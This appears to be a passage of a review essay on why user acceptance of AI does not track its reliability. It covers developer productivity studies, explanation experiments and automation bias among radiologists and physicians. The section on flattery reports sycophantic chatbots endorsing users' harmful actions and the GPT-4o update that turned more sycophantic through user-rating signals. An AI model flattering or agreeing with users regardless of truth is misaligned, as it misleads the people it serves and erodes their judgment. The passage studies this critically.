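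Choung and colleagues also tell designers to build in values that make AI trustworthy, and they hope their framework will help encourage "appropriate levels of trust". So they recognize that trust can be too high. But a designer could not work out the appropriate level for a voice assistant from either survey, because neither measured how often the assistants were right.

This matters less for the products in the study than it would elsewhere. When a voice assistant plays the wrong song, the user notices and loses a few seconds. Choung and colleagues acknowledge that consumer devices tend to carry lower risks, but they expect trust to be even more critical in areas such as self-driving cars and medical decisions, where mistakes do more harm and a patient or passenger may not be able to spot them in time.

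Another problem with the reply is that even purely descriptive researchers have to choose what to measure. A study of how often people follow a system's wrong answers would be just as descriptive as a study of how often they intend to use it. Since acceptance researchers have mostly chosen to measure intention, people who consult their work learn how to increase use but not when to stop increasing it.

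### Trust that doesn't track reliability

Few people dispute that an AI can be more reliable on some cases than on others. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Trust in Healthcare* (Asan, Bayrak and Choudhury, 2020) describes a skin cancer detection system that could well do worse on dark-skinned patients, because less than 5 percent of its training data came from them. A clinician who knew this could use the system mainly on the patients it suits. Some systems also keep learning during use, or give different outputs for the same input, which makes their past performance a poorer guide to future performance.

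The more contentious premise is that trust can go up without reliability going up too. Choung and colleagues' second survey offers some support. People who found smart technologies easy to use also tended to trust them, with path coefficients of 0.56 for human-like trust and 0.51 for functionality trust. A simpler menu does not make a device's answers more accurate, yet people with an easier device seem more inclined to call it reliable. Some of this effect may come from the device working properly, though. One of the questions about ease asked whether people could easily get the technology to do what they wanted, and an assistant that keeps mishearing its owner would score badly on that.

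Human-like trust is a clearer case, since a friendlier manner could persuade people that a device cares about them without making it more competent. That kind of trust predicted intention almost as well as trust in the device's functions did. But the two correlated at 0.75, and Choung and colleagues analysed them in separate models, so their results can't show whether human-like trust would still predict intention among people who rated the device equally competent.

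The supplement that counted the outcomes of trust also counted its causes. The system's capability was the most studied cause, with a count of 92. Anthropomorphism was second with 67, and explainability had 41. The count for capability does not show that people trust good systems more than bad ones, a finding that would give the critics less to worry about. The supplement defines capability as the ability to perform tasks "competently and reliably", but it takes the idea from a 1995 model of trust in organizations, in which trust rests on a person's belief about someone else's ability. The count does not separate studies that tested how often a system was right from studies that asked people how capable it seemed. Surveys like Choung and colleagues' can only do the latter. The count also measures how often researchers studied capability, not how strongly it affected trust.

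Two small studies in Switzerland raise the possibility that even perceived capability matters less than one might expect. For *Propensity Matters*, Karg, Ritz and Asprion (2025) surveyed 105 students about ChatGPT. They adapted Lee and See's account of trust in automation, in which people judge a machine by its performance, its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). They added each person's propensity to trust, or general readiness to trust. Propensity played a central part, while trust itself influenced the intention to use ChatGPT less than the researchers had expected.

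*Trust in AI Revisited* (2026) repeated the study with 97 employees of a major Swiss bank, using the same questions. Most of the results held up, but performance had significantly predicted trust among the students and did not among the bank employees. The researchers conclude that people's dispositions may shape trust in AI more than the system's features do. If so, an employee who trusts readily would probably trust a poor program too.

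The result is suggestive, but it is weak evidence. With 97 people, a real but modest effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance. "Performance" also means how well the employees thought the system performed. *Digital Trust and AI*, a student thesis on what appears to be the same survey, calls the measure "perceived system performance". And since everyone was judging ChatGPT, the study could not test whether people trust a more accurate system more than a less accurate one. Researchers would have to vary the accuracy to test that, or hold it fixed while changing something else, as some experiments have done.

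Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies, published between 2011 and 2025, of public attitudes to AI in areas such as healthcare, education, security and autonomous vehicles. They found that people's views depended on considerations specific to each sector as well as on technical design and performance. The studies also differed in how far people trusted the institutions involved and thought the AI fair. Many of these non-technical considerations are good reasons to accept or refuse an AI. For example, a patient who distrusts an insurance company has grounds to object to its AI, however accurate it is. But these considerations are not evidence of how often the AI is right, so someone who uses them to decide whether to follow a particular answer will sometimes make the wrong choice.

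These findings support the claim that trust does not always track reliability. They don't show that it never does, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim.

### From more trust to too much reliance

The fifth premise is partly true by definition. If a person's trust already matches an AI's reliability, any further trust is unwarranted, and if she acts on it, she relies on the AI too much. Whether people act on such trust is a question for experiments. In Muir and Moray's pasteurization plant experiment, people who trusted the automatic controls more also watched them less closely, as the critics fear. But Everett and colleagues found many cases where people's stated trust did not match their behaviour. A campaign could therefore raise a hospital's questionnaire scores without changing how its doctors read scans.

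Acceptance research also doesn't fully support this premise. Researchers have evidence that people who trust a system are more willing to use it, but not that they are more likely to act on its wrong answers. A doctor who comes to trust the fracture program might open it on every scan and still check each reading against her own. She would accept the program fully but overrely on it no more than before. According to Pavlou, trust makes a shopping site easier to use because people stop checking, which suggests that greater use and less checking tend to go together. But that explanation was for shoppers, and a hospital could set its doctors a routine that keeps them checking.

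For these reasons the premise is safer as a statement about tendencies. People who trust an AI more tend to check it less and follow it more, and once their trust exceeds the warranted level, some of the extra answers they follow will be ones they should have rejected. Asan and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a user with maximum trust accepts everything the AI recommends. That is closer to a definition of maximum trust than a finding about doctors, but it shows where a policy of always raising trust would lead if it worked.

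### What critics would aim for instead

The philosopher Onora O'Neill made the general point about people and institutions before the current wave of AI. Her talk *What we don't understand about trust* (O'Neill, 2013) disputes the common view that society has lost trust and ought to have more of it. She called having more trust a stupid aim. She wanted more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy, and gave the example of investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and handed him their savings.

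O'Neill also doubts that polls measure anything useful here. If someone asked whether you trust fishmongers, she says, a sensible response would be "To do what?" She might trust a certain schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. Choung and colleagues' second survey has this problem. They asked people whether smart technologies in general are dependable, but a person may reasonably depend on a device to set a timer and not to give medical advice.

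She argues instead that people who want to be trusted should become trustworthy and give others usable evidence of it. She trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it takes them back without asking questions. The shop has made itself vulnerable to her, since this policy would be expensive if it sold bad socks. A company selling an AI program to a hospital could do something similar by agreeing to pay for the program's mistakes. That would give the hospital a better reason for trust than a reassuring interface would, although its doctors would still need to know which scans the program gets wrong.

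Asan and colleagues apply this argument to clinicians, writing that "maximizing the user's trust does not necessarily yield the best decisions" and that unnecessarily high trust could have catastrophic consequences where lives are at stake. They add that, in current practice, a clinician who departs from standard care because an AI recommended it is responsible for any resulting harm to the patient. They propose "optimal trust" instead, in which the clinician and the AI each keep some skepticism about the other's decisions, and the right amount depends on how capable each is.

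Their article is an opinion piece with no experiment. They support raising trust, and call the lack of it a significant drawback for the adoption of AI in healthcare, but they concede that nobody knows how to measure the optimal level of trust. A harder problem, which O'Neill avoids, is that no single level suits a program that does much better on routine scans than on unusual ones.

Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) run into the same difficulty in *How Much Trust is Enough?* when they try to turn the critique into a practical tool. They argue that raising trust was crucial when designers needed to get people to adopt technology, but that overreliance is now also a problem, so they want to help researchers interpret scores on an existing trust questionnaire. After showing participants a short video, they asked 711 people about facial recognition in policing and 227 about paying by face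 scan, and had them describe their trust in both words and numbers. They consider it healthy to trust a system "moderately" or "mostly", but think someone who trusts it "completely" may be trusting it too much.

This reverses the usual reading of a trust scale, in which the top score is the best, and it is a useful warning to companies that celebrate top scores. But Beltrão and colleagues set the healthy range without measuring how well either technology works, so the range is the same for an accurate system and a poor one. Someone who "mostly" trusts a face scanner that is wrong half the time is in the healthy range but badly miscalibrated. Beltrão and colleagues do say that researchers should interpret the scores in context, and the system's error rate would have to be a large part of that context.

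Researchers who study behaviour instead of questionnaires still can't tell from it alone whether trust is calibrated, according to the economist Bernd Irlenbusch. His *Human Trust in AI* (2026) surveys experiments, mostly from 2020 onwards, in which people made decisions with real incentives. He concludes that researchers can't infer calibration from use, acceptance, disclosure of data or delegation alone, and have to compare the behaviour with evidence about whether the system deserves trust.

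One of his examples is a large field experiment by Godinho de Matos and Adjerid, who found that people can agree to share more data when a consent form that complies with European privacy law gives them more information and control. The company would see the same increase whether people understood what would happen to their data or merely found the form reassuring, but their trust would be better informed only if they understood. The other experiments on data that Irlenbusch describes raise similar doubts. For example, people share more when they are competing with others, so an increase in sharing is weak evidence that they trust whoever collects the data.

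He is equally cautious about judging people who refuse to use AI. Some reject a useful system despite credible evidence that it works, which he counts as underreliance. But others object on principle, for example because they think a person should make certain decisions, and may have no mistaken belief about the AI's accuracy. An employer who knows only that a tenth of the staff never open the program can't tell which kind of refusal it is. Acceptance research would measure behaviour more accurately if it used logs of actual use instead of stated intentions, but a log of a doctor overruling the fracture program on forty scans doesn't record how many of those patients had a fracture.

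## When liking and trust rise but accuracy does not

A hospital that did record how many of those patients had a fracture could compare its doctors' opinions of the program with how it affects their accuracy. Researchers have made such comparisons for decades, first with ordinary software and then with AI. If liking, trust and perceived usefulness always rose and fell with performance, an employer could safely try to increase any of them, and critics of acceptance research would have little to object to.

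### Preferring the worse tool

People sometimes prefer one version of a tool but do better with another. The human factors researchers Anthony Andre and Christopher Wickens summed up this problem in the title of a 1995 article, *When Users Want What's Not Best for Them*, and later researchers call it preference-performance dissociation. In 1993, Robert Bailey had gathered several studies in which people's ratings of a system disagreed with their measured performance. He argued for treating the two separately, and *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ* reports a later experiment that supports his view.

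A list of such cases doesn't show how common they are. In *Measuring usability* (1994), Nielsen and Levy looked at 57 studies and found that preference and performance were correlated in 75 percent of them. Users generally preferred the system they did best with, so a designer who had no time to test performance could usually have chosen well by asking people which version they liked.

The link looks weaker in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, Hornbæk and Law's analysis of raw data from 73 studies. Satisfaction had a correlation of only 0.20 with efficiency, such as the time a task took, and 0.16 with effectiveness, such as the number of errors. Satisfaction therefore accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in effectiveness. The two findings are compatible, because people can usually prefer the better system even though a satisfaction score is a poor predictor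 of how many mistakes someone makes with it.

The timing of the questions also seems to matter. Acceptance surveys mostly collect ratings after use, but in the experiment that supported Bailey, the ratings people gave after using a system were a poor guide to performance. Their confidence in their own accuracy during use was a better guide.

### Programmers who felt faster

Researchers can check perceived usefulness against measured performance. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) did this with 16 experienced programmers. The study came from METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do.

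The programmers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly chose, with equal odds, whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24 percent. Afterwards, they believed it had saved 20 percent. But tasks took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI. For a task that would take an hour without AI, they expected to need about 46 minutes, later thought they had needed 48, and actually needed about 71. The 95 percent confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 percent, so it may have been slight, but even a 2 percent slowdown is far from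 the 20 percent saving they believed in. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a saving of 39 percent and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38 percent.

The programmers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual time, with or without AI. They could tell a long task from a short one, but they were wrong about whether AI would speed up their work or slow it down.

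Perceived usefulness was therefore high but mistaken. After the study, 69 percent of the programmers kept using Cursor. An acceptance researcher who had surveyed them would have used TAM to predict this continued use correctly.

The trial is evidence that the programmers overused AI, not that they followed its wrong answers. They used it on tasks that, on average, they would have finished sooner without it. Nobody had to use AI, so programmers who wanted to be fast could have stopped if they had noticed that it was slowing them down. For this reason, Becker and colleagues count over-optimism as one of five likely causes of the slowdown. But the programmers did check the AI's code. They kept fewer than 44 percent of the passages it generated in Cursor, three quarters said they read every line, and more than half said they often had to make major changes.

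Some of the programmers may have had good reasons to keep using Cursor. One said that working with AI felt like less effort, and Becker and colleagues doubt that so many kept using Cursor only because they misjudged their speed. Accepting slower work because it is easier can be sensible, but these programmers thought AI made their work both easier and faster.

The slowdown finding comes from a small group of developers working on mature projects that they knew very well and that averaged more than a million lines of code. METR (2025) later said it considered the conclusion that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" much more robust than the conclusion that AI slows developers down.

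People can also underestimate what AI does for them. In an experiment by Sida Peng and others, AI sped programmers up by 56 percent when they wrote a simple web server, a task that suited it well. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that the programmers estimated their own gain at about 35 percent. So the two experiments do not show a constant bias in AI's favour that a manager could subtract.

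### What happened when the tools improved

The slowdown probably no longer holds. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment using newer tools, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning programmers an estimated 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals included no effect.

METR regards even these figures as unreliable, mainly because the programmers had come to like AI so much. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it. In a survey, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore probably missed the tasks where AI helps most. Lower pay than in the first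 trial may also have discouraged people from taking part. METR thinks AI was likely speeding programmers up by early 2026, but it could not establish by how much.

Here acceptance made usefulness harder to measure, because when people like a tool too much to work without it, researchers can't compare their work with and without it. The programmers' reluctance may have been justified, since anyone who saves 18 hours on a task has good reason to keep using the tool. But the programmers in the first trial had also felt that AI was saving them time.

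METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and published the results in May. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. Respondents reported smaller gains in the value of what they produced, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. One reason for the difference may be that people use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that matter less, such as building an unnecessary interactive chart.

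METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. The researchers suspect that their colleagues lowered their answers because they knew about the earlier trial. They also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. They could see public work by two of them and were confident that both had overstated the gain. But the researchers did not measure everyone's output, and only about 2 percent of the people they emailed replied. The survey therefore gives a reason to doubt large claims, but it does not show how far off the typical claim is.

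Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) found a similar pattern when they reviewed 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*. In the 27 that set out to study productivity, 71 percent of the results based on developers' perceptions were positive, compared with 55 percent of those based on objective measures. Objective results were also about twice as likely to be negative (14 percent compared with 7 percent). Wittig and colleagues call this comparison exploratory, partly because many of the results came from the same papers.

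Part of the gap may come from the questionnaires. A developer who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that the tool made no difference or that it slowed her down. A survey of such statements can measure benefit but not harm.

More than half of the objective results were still positive, so the developers' impressions matched the direction of those results more often than not, as Nielsen and Levy would have expected. More surprisingly, five of the eight results on what developers thought of the AI's own quality were negative, mostly because of wrong code or invented facts. People can evidently find a tool useful while believing that it is often wrong, and a developer who does has good reason to keep checking its work.

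### Counting accepted suggestions

Companies that make coding assistants can measure approval without a survey by counting how many of the AI's suggestions programmers accept. In the example of the 100 X-rays, two doctors with the same acceptance rate could get very different results. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the acceptance rate is a good guide to results in practice.

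They gave 243 people, most of them computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI. Others had one of seven language models, either as autocomplete, which suggests code as the person types, or in a chat window. The table shows the three types of model that the researchers tested both ways. The acceptance rates are for autocomplete only, while the other columns combine autocomplete and chat.

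| Model | Suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating out of 10 | Time per task compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 4.2 | 10 seconds more |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 3.3 | 64 seconds less |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 5.1 | 78 seconds less |

People without AI needed 400 seconds per task on average. The larger CodeLlama model seems to have saved its users about a minute, while the smaller one did not save them any time. A company choosing between the two by acceptance rate would pick the smaller one, and it would make the same mistake if it used the helpfulness ratings. GPT-3.5 did best in every column, so approval was not always misleading.

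Several of these gaps could be due to chance. Neither the difference between 9 and 5 percent acceptance nor the 64 seconds saved with the larger CodeLlama was statistically significant. The chat-window comparison of the CodeLlama models gives stronger evidence. People finished tasks about 23 percent faster with the larger model (confidence interval 3 to 39 percent), but they copied code from its replies about as often as from the smaller model's, 27 percent of the time versus 29. The safest reading is that people's approval did not reflect a real difference in usefulness. The experiment does not establish that people accept more from worse models.

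Participants' comments suggest why the larger CodeLlama was unpopular. Its autocomplete suggestions often seemed to have little to do with the existing code, and some were in the wrong programming language. In the chat window, it took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the others. The delay did not significantly affect participants' performance, but it seems to have annoyed them.

An acceptance rate also records only the keypress, and programmers often accept a suggestion to see it properly laid out and then delete it. Mozannar and colleagues therefore checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama remained more often than those from the smaller CodeLlama, which is consistent with the task completion times. Checking what remains measures reliance better than counting acceptances, although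 wrong code can also remain for a minute.

Mozannar and colleagues did not count how often people kept faulty suggestions, so their study cannot show overreliance. Participants rejected almost nine in ten autocomplete suggestions, so they were not accepting them indiscriminately. The more obvious danger is that a manager relies on the acceptance rate when deciding which model to buy.

More recent papers also describe a gap between feeling productive and producing more. *AIDev* (2026), a paper on AI coding agents on GitHub, cites research in which acceptance rates were better than crude output measures at predicting how productive programmers felt. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a rollout at Microsoft, reports that developers who accept more suggestions generally say they feel more productive and satisfied. But some field experiments that gave AI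 to randomly chosen developers found no significant change in the number of code changes that projects adopted, while one found a significant increase. Acceptance rates seem to measure satisfaction fairly well, but managers need another measure for productivity.

### Explanations that persuade either way

Designers often add explanations to an AI's answers in the hope that people will notice when the reasoning makes no sense. By 2020, several experiments seemed to confirm that explanations improved decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that these experiments shared a flaw: the AI alone did better than the people it was helping. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 percent of the time on their own and 75 percent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate,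 anything that makes people agree with it more often raises their score, so the study could not distinguish an explanation that informed people from one that merely persuaded them.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered reasoning questions from the LSAT. Some saw only the AI's answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words that supported the answer for reviews, and short written arguments for LSAT questions.

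On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations did not add to this benefit. They tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. With explanations, participants agreed with the AI more often but did not get better at choosing when to agree, like the doctor who goes from accepting a random half of the program's answers to accepting a random 60 percent.

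This experiment shows overreliance, because the explanations led people to follow wrong answers that they would otherwise have rejected. The size of the effect may not carry over to current chatbots, because Bansal and colleagues used much simpler AI systems, at least for the reviews, and crowd workers judging beer reviews have little to lose. But their method of looking separately at the cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong still applies. If they had reported only how often people agreed with the AI, the explanations would have looked like a success.

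Guo and colleagues found that the main problem in the LSAT data was that people followed the AI on the wrong questions. An explanation that makes every answer more convincing does nothing to fix this.

In a pilot study with beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues highlighted the words that counted against the AI's answer as well as those that supported it. People were less likely to follow the AI's mistakes than when only the supporting words were highlighted. Marking the opposing words in a second colour may draw attention to a complaint at the end of a review when a reader would otherwise stop at a glowing first sentence.

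### Longer answers and more confidence

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how the wording of these explanations affects people's trust.

The 301 participants read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects ranging from science to the humanities, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they tended to overestimate how often the answers were right.

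In a second experiment, the researchers varied how certain the explanations sounded and how long they were. For multiple-choice questions, each model chose its answer before writing the explanation, so a longer explanation could not make the answer more accurate. People were still more confident in answers with longer explanations.

The finding about length is more convincing than the finding that people overestimate the models' accuracy in general. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions across the range of the models' confidence to cover easy and hard ones evenly, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent of them right. Someone who knew that chatbots usually do better might reasonably have guessed too high, but that would not explain why the same person trusted a long explanation more than a short one.

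The experiments show miscalibrated trust, but only a risk of overreliance. Most participants knew little about the subjects of the multiple-choice questions, and earlier research had found that people without expertise do hardly better than chance on them. Chance is about a quarter with four options, so such people would do better following even a model that is right half the time than answering alone. The danger is greater when people could look up the answer but a long explanation makes that seem unnecessary. The researchers also found that people judged answers more accurately when the wording reflected the model's confidence, so designers can also use wording to inform people.

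### Flattery and the GPT-4o rollback

An explanation can make an answer more persuasive without changing it. A chatbot can also win approval through the answer itself, by flattering people or agreeing with them whether or not they are right. This tendency is called sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone.

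In one experiment, the researchers had participants talk to an AI about a real conflict in their own lives. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI were afterward more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to a less agreeable one. Yet people rated the sycophantic responses as higher in quality, had more trust in the AI that gave them, and were more willing to use it again.

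Acceptance researchers measure all three, since a rating of an answer's quality is close to perceived usefulness, and willingness to use the AI again is a behavioural intention. A company that used an ordinary acceptance survey to compare the two versions would conclude that the sycophantic one was better.

The experiments come close to showing overreliance, because people changed their view of a conflict after an AI agreed with them too readily. But a private quarrel often has no correct answer, and some participants may have been in the right. The lack of a clear answer also makes sycophancy hard for users to detect. A doctor may eventually learn that she missed a fracture, whereas someone who decides not to apologize to a friend may never find out whether the advice was bad.

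User approval can shape a product as well as measure it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had, among other changes, added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the changes together had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

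Approval also affected the decision to release the update. OpenAI's standard test results looked good, and users in a limited trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and later said that this was the wrong decision.

This illustrates the second premise of the critics' argument in a real product, although nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the model to flatter people. The account does not establish how much the ratings contributed, because the company had made several changes at once. It also does not show how many people acted on bad advice, so it is evidence of a risk, not of overreliance. Defenders of user feedback can point out that many users soon complained about the flattery, so users did not like everything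 that had earned a thumbs-up. People can enjoy one flattering answer but dislike a chatbot that constantly flatters them, and a company that looks only at ratings of single answers could easily miss the difference.

### Trusting summaries after fifteen minutes

Some people say they are willing to stop checking an AI very soon after they start using it. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tested CoSLR, an AI system that helps researchers with systematic literature reviews, which are structured surveys of everything published on a question. CoSLR drafts search terms, summarizes papers and writes a report. It pauses at certain points until the researcher approves its work, so that a person can check everything before it goes into the review.

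The 63 participants, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, watched a short video and used the system for about 15 minutes. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Twenty-two, or 35 percent, answered 4 or 5, which Islam and colleagues take to mean that they would accept the summaries unchecked. Another 19 answered 1 or 2, and 22 answered 3.

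These answers show only a risk of overreliance. The researchers did not observe whether anyone skipped a check or measure whether the summaries were accurate. If the summaries were excellent, the 22 might have been roughly right to trust them, though they could hardly have established that in 15 minutes. The question is also a little ambiguous, because someone can trust an unchecked summary a lot and still check it before publishing. Trust was not high overall, since this item averaged 3.02, the lowest in the evaluation.

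Still, the approval points do little if people are ready to approve without checking. A CoSLR user could pass each one with a single confirmation, without opening any of the papers. Islam and colleagues suggest that fluent, fast and well-organized output makes a system pleasant to use but also makes people feel less need to check it. Their study does not test this directly, but the effect would explain why Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised confidence.

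People who trusted the unchecked output more also expected the system to save them more time, with a modest correlation of 0.30. None of them had finished a review, so they could not base their estimates on measured savings. Islam and colleagues think both answers may partly reflect a general attitude towards AI. The question about time also had no option for expecting to save none. Wittig and colleagues found a version of this problem in surveys of programmers.

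An acceptance researcher would see the 22 as the most promising customers, because they trusted the system and tended to expect more from it. Finding out whether they were also its most careless users would require putting errors into the summaries and seeing who caught them.

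## Overreliance at work and the effect of adoption targets

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested which radiologists would catch errors in an AI's suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, or breast X-rays, on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from a new AI system. There was no such system, and the researchers had decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

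The experiment tested automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The table shows how often radiologists gave the right grade.

| Radiologists | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced group, averaging more than 15 years of work, got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The inexperienced radiologists were also less confident in their own grades, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*. This fits the older finding that operators weigh their trust in a machine against their trust in themselves.

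If the higher figures describe the 28 test mammograms with correct suggestions, combining the two columns shows that the inexperienced radiologists graded about 62 percent of the 40 mammograms correctly and the very experienced about 71 percent. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70 percent. The inexperienced radiologists would therefore have done better by accepting every suggestion, because they rejected some correct ones as well as being misled by wrong ones. Telling them to trust the system less would not have solved this, since they seem to have had little idea which suggestions to doubt.

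These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, points out that real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40 and that no patient depended on the answers in the experiment. The radiologists also graded every image with a suggestion in view, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 they would have got right without one.

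### Misses and false alarms

A more recent study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), used a real AI product. The researchers recruited ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 cases without AI and the same 60 with it six weeks later, while a device tracked their eyes. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 cases where it raised a false alarm.

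Without AI, the readers caught a median of 71 percent of the cancers that the AI missed, but with it they caught 39 percent. On the false alarms, they correctly cleared 39 percent of cases with the AI, up from 21 percent without it.

The readers always worked without AI first, so they could have changed between rounds for other reasons. But seeing the same cases twice should, if anything, have helped them the second time. The eye-tracking results also fit with less searching. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' eyes settled on points in the image slightly less often, 0.44 times a second versus 0.47.

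Experience seems to protect people better against an AI's false alarms than against its misses, perhaps because a reader can examine and dismiss a marked spot but has nothing to check when the AI misses something. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI flagged a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Taib and colleagues' readers were also experienced, but they still overlooked cancers that the AI had missed.

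Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes an editorial by the radiologist Paola Clauser that accompanied the study. Clauser advised each institution to test its AI regularly on cases that represent its own patients, because readers who have become used to a good system may not notice when a software update makes it worse.

### A randomized trial with trained doctors

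*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan that provides the clearest evidence that wrong advice itself causes worse decisions. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three other doctors scored the answers without knowing who had received which version.

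Doctors who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the harm was confined to those cases, the doctors' scores on them fell by about 28 points on average.

All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training did not fully protect them, but Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained doctors to compare them with, so the training may have reduced the harm.

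People follow bad advice from other people too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and it hurt their accuracy about equally. A hospital that wants its doctors to resist an AI's errors may therefore be asking for something they find difficult with any confident colleague.

These experiments don't show that AI makes doctors worse overall, because all of them contained many more errors than a working system would make. With a realistic error rate, the researchers would have needed thousands of cases. Sánchez assesses the overall effect using MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two people. Readers with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and had 44 percent less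 reading to do. If they had been missing many of the cancers that the AI missed, one would expect more cancers to be found between screenings, but there was no such increase.

Doctors may also be more independent in a busy clinic than in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which only some doctors received help from a chatbot. The researchers found no systematic difference between the two groups' clinical notes, which is good evidence that doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. But the trial did not include deliberately wrong advice, and doctors who mostly ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result.

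### Losing the skill to disagree

The experiments so far concern people who have an AI's answer in front of them. People who rely on an AI for long enough may also do worse when it is switched off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect among doctors who examine the bowel with a camera (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). A standard measure of these doctors' skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

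In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies, and from then on they used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

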